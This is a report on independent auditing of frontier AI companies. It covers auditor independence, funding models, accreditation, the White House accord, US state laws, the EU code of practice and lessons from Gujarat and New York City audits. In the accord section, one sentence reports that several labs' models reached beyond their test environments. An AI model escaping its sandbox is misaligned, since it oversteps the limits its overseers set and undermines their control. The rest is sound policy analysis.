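About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group. J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

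The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because almost all of the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where it found a factory at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the factory was only slightly over. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences.

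Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no random comparison. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody rechecks can take a higher fee and still invent the numbers. An auditor who wants the factory's business next year gains from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody occasionally rechecks the work.

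The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, arguing that independent auditors would unsurprisingly do better than ones the factory picks and pays. He also pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works such as schools. But he conceded that the study helped overcome resistance inside the regulator. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator's leaders approved similar rules in 2012 and introduced them three years later. Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee.

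### Why AI is a harder case

The lottery would be the hardest part to copy. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, many of them for governments. If just three organisations can judge whether a model would sabotage its developer, a lottery gives each company a one in three chance of drawing its favourite, and all three organisations know they will work with the same company again.

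Rechecking is less of a deterrent when auditors write few reports. A Gujarat audit team could take on 15 factories a year, which meant 45 visits. If it faked ten visits, and each visit had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked by the engineers, the chance that they rechecked at least one fake was 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An AI auditor might publish only two reports a year, and at the same rate the chance that anyone rechecks at least one of them is 36%. So an overseer would have to recheck most AI audits, at least in part, and each recheck shows the company's secrets to another team.

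Accuracy is also harder to define for an AI audit. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence and disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. A bonus for agreeing with a second auditor might just reward caution. Bonuses for finding planted flaws would be safer, because the overseer already knows what the flaws are.

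Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as it would with a frontier developer. They also think auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, even when the companies they audit hire them. But they add that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

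The Gujarat system's fixed fee and separate source of money could transfer to AI much more easily than its lottery, because they do not depend on having many auditors.

### Who could pay

At present, a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies supports most evaluators. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular alternative, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026, before the industry grows used to companies paying. These are the main models on offer:

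| Model | Who would choose the auditor | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | The company | Needs no new institution | A lenient auditor gets more work |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | No single company can punish an auditor by withholding its fee | The companies may jointly control the fund |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer loses money if the audit misses something | The insurer has no stake in losses it does not cover |
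| Government body | The government | Can handle state secrets and compel access, if the law allows | Slow to hire, and open to political pressure |
| Industry body | The body's staff | Can pay for scarce experts and computing power | Members may write easy rules for themselves |
| Supervised private market | The company or the supervisor | Competing auditors, who can lose their licences | Depends on a good supervisor |

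If the company pays the auditor, the contract can guarantee the fee for this year's audit whatever it finds. This doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the auditor may still worry that a critical report will lose it next year's work.

With a pooled fund, companies would not pay their auditors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. The paper argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support enough evaluators. The Forum could start such a fund quickly, but it belongs to the companies, so the fund would need managers the companies cannot dismiss. Contributions should also be compulsory, because otherwise a company that disliked an audit could stop paying.

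Insurers are an attractive choice to pay auditors because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. However, Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving to exclude AI harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Payout limits are a further problem, because an insurer that would pay at most $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than a billion-dollar one.

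Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated. They therefore recommend that governments carry out the safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle security, governance and black-box tests under public oversight. Under this arrangement, officials with security clearance would see some of the most dangerous secrets. The government's share of the work could require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure how well it works.

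### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led industry body in an essay titled "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explains that the body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The firms it polices pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

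Hassabis wants the body to include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community. It would write the testing methods and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. The industry would probably fund it, and the funding has to be enough to attract top researchers and pay for large-scale tests. That funding would be an advantage over an ordinary government agency, because evaluators who could earn several times as much at a frontier developer have a good reason to leave.

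Critics quoted in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) doubt that the proposed standards body would be strict. An analyst at the research firm Gartner argued that self-regulation is unworkable because companies must put their shareholders first. Another critic expected members to dominate the working groups and write standards that suited them, though he still preferred imperfect standards soon to perfect ones late. A third worried that tests led by the US government would focus on intelligence and industrial policy and neglect issues that matter to business customers, such as privacy and reliability.

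One supporter, the chief information officer of a technology company, thought the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was a better model than FINRA. The American nuclear industry set up INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it sends teams of experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. The operators knew that a second accident anywhere could close all their plants. AI companies may face a similar danger, but they compete much more directly than power stations do, and an OpenAI engineer could not inspect Anthropic without learning how to take its customers. INPO also keeps its reports on individual plants from the public, so outsiders would still have to trust the industry's own account.

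*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested something close to this for AI, with American and Chinese companies reviewing each other's models. This would ease the shortage of experts, but it would also give the companies' secrets to their closest rivals.

### Requirements beyond payment

An auditor with a fully independent income can still fail, for example by misunderstanding the evidence or never seeing it. A credible system must meet at least nine other requirements, and each has a drawback.

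| Requirement | Failure it is meant to prevent | Evidence that it matters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares in the company or other business with it | The auditor softens a finding to protect other income | Enron paid Andersen more for other work than for auditing | Rules out some large firms and many former AI staff |
| Expertise in AI and in auditing | The auditor believes a false claim | The FAA misunderstood Boeing's MCAS software | The right people are scarce and expensive |
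| Guaranteed access | The company shows only favourable evidence | EY relied on documents that Wirecard supplied | More people know the secrets |
| Control over the published text | The company rewrites the conclusions | METR was able to publish criticism of Anthropic | The auditor may publish a mistake |
| Disclosure of redactions | Readers think they have seen all the evidence | METR could warn readers that its best evidence was missing | The description may hint at the secret |
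| Protection from retaliation | The auditor stays quiet to keep its access | Andersen moved an expert off Enron's audit after Enron complained | The company may be stuck with a poor auditor |
| Liability for careless work | The auditor signs without checking | Only indirect, from lawsuits against financial auditors | Small auditors may avoid the riskiest models |
| Accreditation and inspection | An unqualified firm sells audits | American inspectors found serious gaps in 23% of the financial audits they reviewed in 2025 | Slow to set up, and the rules can go out of date |
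| Consequences for a bad finding | The company ignores the report | Gujarat's worst polluters, who faced the heaviest penalties, cut the most | A false alarm can delay a useful product |

The evidence for most of these is a single case, which is much weaker than a randomised trial. Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI auditors.

### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter calling on all frontier developers to embed independent evaluators. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions.

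The first condition is that evaluators must be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. On the same day, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet this condition, given its existing partnership with Anthropic.

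The second condition is that companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. This is the best protection against one evaluator's blind spots. It also exposes trade secrets to more people, although a company could limit this by giving each organisation only the material for its own subject.

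The third covers publication. Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they agreed to. They should also be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. The company may redact the report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's right to redact METR's November assessment was broader than this, although the company could probably have justified many of the same cuts as protecting intellectual property.

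The letter does not name anyone to settle such disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration, and later a standards body. In their scheme, the board receives the full report and the public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, but the final record shows what it objected to and how the auditor replied. This makes it harder for the company to pressure the auditor in private.

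The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. For a nonprofit such as METR, which takes no fees from AI companies, losing access would probably hurt more than losing money. A company could promise access for a fixed period, say two years, and give up the right to end it early because of an unwelcome finding.

Protection from retaliation should not excuse careless work. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have much less money than the developers they check, so one large lawsuit could ruin them. A company whose share price fell after an honest report might sue the auditor, and an auditor facing that risk might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest models. A reasonable compromise would protect honest findings reached by accepted methods, but make an auditor liable, up to some multiple of its fee, if it signed off on tests it never ran.

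The fifth condition is access equal to that of the senior employees who assess the same risks for the company, including private conversations with staff. Only a law or a binding contract can guarantee this access, but an auditor without either can still discourage the company from refusing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, much as a financial auditor may decline to give an opinion.

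The letter mentions AEF-1, the Forum's standard for AI evaluations, as one way to make such terms routine. Under the AEF-1 rules that Brundage and colleagues describe, evaluators disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. They choose their own methods, and their pay cannot depend on the results. A report should identify the evaluator and explain the evaluation's scope and any limits on access or publication, so that readers can tell whether the evaluator investigated freely for a month or spent a week running the company's own tests.

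According to the AI Evaluator Forum, the early adopters of AEF-1 include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of which helped to found the Forum. Their adoption shows that the standard suits the evaluators who promoted it, but it is little evidence of whether a reluctant company would accept it. The letter's signatories include the heads of several evaluation organisations, who would get more work if companies followed their advice. But their conditions would also restrict them, and the rule against other business with AI companies could cost some of them money.

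### Close ties and scarce experts

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, according to Curi. Others object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long regarded AI as a possible cause of catastrophe.

Curi gives two examples involving METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the hacking incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

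Family ties and recent jobs are ordinary conflicts of interest, and the usual remedies are for the evaluator to disclose them and keep the person concerned out of that audit. A shared outlook is more difficult to address, because no rule can require an auditor to have no opinion about AI. Someone who thinks the technology is dangerous may also look harder for problems, which is useful in an auditor. But if most evaluators come from the same circle, they may share the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it appears. They may also exaggerate a danger without noticing. It would help to include evaluators from outside that circle, as the letter's second condition implies, and to publish tests that a sceptic can rerun.

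Any strict rule on independence makes the shortage of experts worse. In other industries, an auditor often counts as dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An AI auditor whose only income was equal fees from six frontier developers would get 16.7% from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. An auditor could also reduce its dependence by working for smaller AI companies, hospitals or governments.

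Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in one or recently worked for one. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited company, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. A recent employee could do a narrow technical job, such as checking fine-tuning settings, without leading the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics as auditors, since they have many of the necessary skills and would often welcome the extra income.

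### Accreditation and good names

A company can use a weak audit to improve its reputation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an auditor that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. She also warns about auditors that check controls they helped to design. The White House accord does not define who is qualified to assess the companies or what independence means.

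A company could also hire several auditors and publish only the best result. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each auditor has a 40% chance of missing it. If three auditors work independently, the chance that at least one gives the model a clean report is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. An overseer could prevent this by requiring companies to register every audit before it starts, so that a missing report would be obvious.

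Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts, undergo independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, be accredited. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Her firm would gain if only accredited firms were allowed to do audits. Her warning about narrow audits is still sound, but her financial interest is a reason to look closely at what accreditation would measure.

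The most relevant existing scheme is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations should manage their AI, including who is responsible and how they assess risks. Private firms certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers, such as the competence of their auditors, and national accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to recognise. The certificate covers a company's management and not the abilities of each model, so a company certified by an accredited firm could still release a model that helps people make weapons.

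If governments accepted only this kind of accreditation, they might admit firms that are good at reading policies and exclude small groups that are good at breaking models. Brundage and colleagues propose separate endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity and testing models' abilities. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. America's professional body for accountants and AIUC, an AI insurance start-up, now sell a service that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

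Good accreditation also needs agreed audit methods to examine auditors on. Nine governments and the EU have started to develop these through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. However, the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of AI agents, two of the hardest parts of a frontier audit.

### An auditor of auditors

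Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when examined, but someone also has to check its later work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit similar to the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to government approval, and inspect audits. It could also fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation. As a private body, it could pay higher salaries than a government agency.

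They suggest that the body test auditors by having a second one repeat an audit with the same access. This is the AI equivalent of the engineers' visits in Gujarat, and probably the most valuable thing it could do. To stop any one government or industry from controlling the body, several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing. It would also have several sources of money.

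Such a body could also select and pay auditors. It might collect a compulsory levy from frontier developers, choose among accredited auditors, assign each one for about three years, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. That would keep most of the Gujarat package without relying on a yearly random draw from a handful of organisations. Giving one body these roles would also concentrate a lot of power, and if it became lenient, every audit would suffer. Setting it up would probably take new laws, and until then the pressure on developers has to come from customers, investors and insurers.

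### Why internal audit cannot substitute

A company can start an internal audit team without waiting for any of this. The team checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Large listed companies and banks usually have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that such a team could check areas that outside tests of a model rarely cover, such as who can use an unreleased model and whether staff follow the rules for releasing one.

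Internal auditors can work at the company all year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major releases at frontier developers, so an outsider who came once a year would arrive after three or more releases. Internal auditors can also read the most sensitive records without any secret leaving the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with a permanent head inside the company and outside specialists for particular tasks.

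But an internal audit team still works for the company. Its members may own shares, and their careers depend on people who want the product to succeed. At Boeing, an employee whose job was to represent the FAA raised concerns about MCAS internally but did not report them to the agency. The public rarely sees internal audit reports, so a customer who distrusts the company gains almost nothing from them. Brundage and colleagues do not count internal audit as independent for these purposes.

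The best use of an internal audit team is to make the external audit cheaper and the external auditor harder to fool. The auditor can test a sample of the internal team's work, rely on it where it proves sound, and spend the time saved on questions that the company has an incentive to avoid. The internal team can then check every week whether managers are fixing the problems the auditor found.

### What should follow a bad finding

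The Gujarat results suggest that an accurate report changes little unless ignoring it has consequences. For a minor fault, it may be enough to set a deadline, as the PCAOB does, and publish the finding if the company misses it. A serious fault, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, should delay the model's release or restrict its use until somebody has tested the fix. A company under commercial pressure may not do this voluntarily, so a regulator or a body like the one Hassabis proposes would need the power to require it.

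Auditors also raise false alarms. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious flaw, and that an auditor finds 60% of the flaws but wrongly reports one in 10% of sound models. The chance that a bad finding is correct is then

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

An automatic ban after one bad finding would be wrong more often than right. If a second auditor with the same error rates independently reports the same flaw, the chance that it is real rises to 80%. A short automatic pause, long enough for a second auditor to check the finding, would therefore be easier to justify than a ban or a request. The second auditor would have to be ready to start immediately, so its contract and access would need to be in place before anyone found a problem.

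## What do current laws and pledges require, and have compulsory audits worked?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to hire a safety auditor. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028. Until then, the closest equivalent to a national requirement is a voluntary accord whose first deadline is 31 December.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks each company should set up:

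1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the faults
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

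The accord contained no dates, so on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By the end of December, Stan reports, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

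The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor that helps write those standards in January would later be checking its own work.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the pact carries no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the pact morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Since the companies set no date for finishing an audit, one of them could sign an audit contract on December 31, receive its first report in 2028 and still have kept its promise.

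The accord requires the auditor to be independent but doesn't define independence, so Accenture might qualify as Anthropic's auditor despite their business partnership. The accord also doesn't guarantee any particular level of access. One company could let its auditor see nearly everything an employee sees, while another could offer little more than an ordinary account.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord includes no commitment to give the public or the government a copy of the report. A hospital choosing a model would find an unpublished audit about as useful as an internal one.

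Even so, six competitors have publicly made the same promise with the same deadline, and in January anyone can ask them who their auditor is and what it may see. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord leaves open turning its measures into law.

### The rules side by side

Several US states have passed laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois has ordered audits. The European Union relies mainly on a code of practice that developers may sign to show they meet their duties under its AI Act.

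| Rule | Who must have an audit | Who does it | Access | What the public gets | What the company may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The six signatories | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Nobody | The developer may use outside evaluators | The developer decides | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that covers outside evaluators' involvement | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
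| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | As in California | As in California | As in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A competent third party that the developer chooses and pays | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | A summary and the redacted audit report, within 30 days | As in California |
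| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | Nobody | Auditors that the state has designated or registered | Depends on the contract | Criteria for designation and a register of auditors | Not specified for audit reports |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions; outside evaluation only | Qualified independent evaluators | Enough to test the model, including versions with few safeguards | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

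### The Illinois audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Its audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have people with expertise in frontier safety, and the lead auditor signs the report. The report lists everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest, so readers can see if any of them used to work for the developer.

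The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. This mostly means confirming that it published and followed a safety framework, made the required disclosures and updated them on time. The framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for considering a model dangerous and its protection of unreleased weights. But the Act does not set those thresholds, so a developer with lax ones could still pass.

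The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. This assessment could reveal a weak safety team even at a company that technically complied.

The access rule is much stronger than anything in the accord. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer cannot withhold a document merely because it contains a trade secret. In return, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

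A strict ban on notes would weaken the audit for little extra secrecy. The auditor might have to compare hundreds of pages from memory, and nobody could later check how it had reached its conclusions. Allowing notes but keeping them on the premises would protect the secrets almost as well.

Under the Act, the developer sends its redacted audit report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, they again get a redacted version. A developer could therefore hide a passage even from the officials who enforce the Act by calling it a trade secret.

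The legislature seems to have expected officials to sometimes hold full copies, because it exempted any unredacted audit reports they held from public records requests. It could easily have required the full report and kept the exemption.

The developer, not the auditor, decides what to cut from the published version. It must describe each cut and give the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The Act does not require the auditor to confirm that the cuts were necessary, although the auditor is the only outsider sure to have read the full text.

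Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest developers covered, which make just over $500 million a year. It is trivial for the largest, so the embarrassment of having a bad report published will probably deter them more than the fine.

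A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audits. The Act lets developers comply with a designated federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it is a pledge and does not legally require an audit.

### California, New York and Virginia

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped the requirement. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor first signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit with a published summary report (*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

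The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the earlier version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York and California now require identical frameworks and model reports.

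Both laws require a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but neither requires their involvement. The law firm Akerman observes that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework.

One rule in SB 53 could make voluntary audits more effective. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Illinois has copied the rule. It could help an auditor who finds that a company's private risk estimates are much worse than its public ones, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials covers only suspected violations of law, and a misleading risk report may now be one.

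In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

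No developer has to use one of these organisations, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, although the audit would not decide the case. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit voluntarily, but also to look for a lenient auditor that a court would still take seriously.

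A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that date, unregistered auditors may not offer or carry out audits of compliance with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that waiting period, an auditor could join the developer days after signing a favourable report.

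The first compulsory audits in Illinois can begin on 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria are due and a year before California's register has to open. So the first Illinois auditors will have to rely on general auditing standards, and developers will have to judge for themselves which auditors are competent.

Virginia is further behind. In its *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly ordered a state commission to study whether to license AI verification organisations and to report by 1 November. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

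### The EU code of practice

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter applies to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones.

Before releasing such a model, a signatory should have independent external evaluators test it, as well as testing it itself. The company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be safe. It can also skip them if it searched for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none.

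The second exception is sensible but easy to abuse. Evaluators are scarce, so a company could search in good faith and find nobody. It could also deter or exclude applicants by setting demanding qualifications and an awkward start date. The company has to justify the lack of outside tests to the EU's AI Office, which is a useful check as long as the office asks who applied.

Signatories also promise to give suitable evaluators free access to the model after its release, including to its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. They promise not to sue or shut out evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. Independent researchers in the United States still lack this kind of safe harbour.

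The outside evaluators need not examine how the company makes decisions, so their work is not a full audit. Unlike Illinois, the EU keeps the regulator's version of the model report separate from the public's. The AI Office gets the full report, while the public may get only a summary.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would go further than the accord, but none has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They would also leave stricter state laws in place.

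Representative Lori Trahan's proposed FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but, according to Transformer, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as an aircraft maker needs a type certificate. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

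### New York City's law on hiring tools

No compulsory audit of a frontier developer has taken place yet, so nobody can say how well such audits work. But governments have tried them on simpler algorithms, and New York City's attempt went badly.

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

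The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Its main result is a number for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

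In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers to check compliance with the law. They found 18 audit reports, or fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Under the city's narrow rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human decision. A company whose recruiters consider the score alongside a CV can therefore conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

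Wright and colleagues call the result *null compliance*. An employer that is ignoring the law looks the same from outside as one that has no hiring software or one that has decided its software isn't covered. A regulator has to investigate all three kinds of employer to find the ones ignoring the law.

Employers can also use this discretion after seeing the results. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If half of the other 70 publish their audits, and the 30 with bad results all decide that the law does not apply to them, the public will find 35 audits, none with a ratio below 0.8.

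For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the same law and found that it had not created an effective auditing system. The law left key terms unclear, including what counts as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers decided what they meant in practice. Auditors also had difficulty getting the data they needed.

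The city did little to find employers that had avoided the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right place. Few candidates could have complained, because they often learn about a tool only if the employer decides the law applies and notifies them.

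The city checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible cases. The low number of published audits may therefore be due as much to weak enforcement as to the wording of the law, and Wright and colleagues' figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

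The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which companies meet that threshold and publishes their names, so a company cannot quietly leave itself out the way employers did in New York.

Each of these companies must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it has met its DSA obligations, such as letting users report illegal posts, keeping a public archive of advertisements and reducing the risks its service creates for elections or children. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If any opinion is not positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not.

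The company chooses its auditor. The auditor must not provide the company with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can audit the same company for up to ten years in a row, so it may depend on one client for a long time.

The companies published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did many of the audits. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired the consulting firm FTI, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired Holistic AI, which specializes in checking algorithms.

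A company has three months to publish each report and may first remove confidential business information, details that would make its service less secure, and anything that could harm users or public security. It must send the Commission and its national regulator the complete version and its reasons for the cuts. Officials can therefore check whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing test result, but outside researchers cannot.

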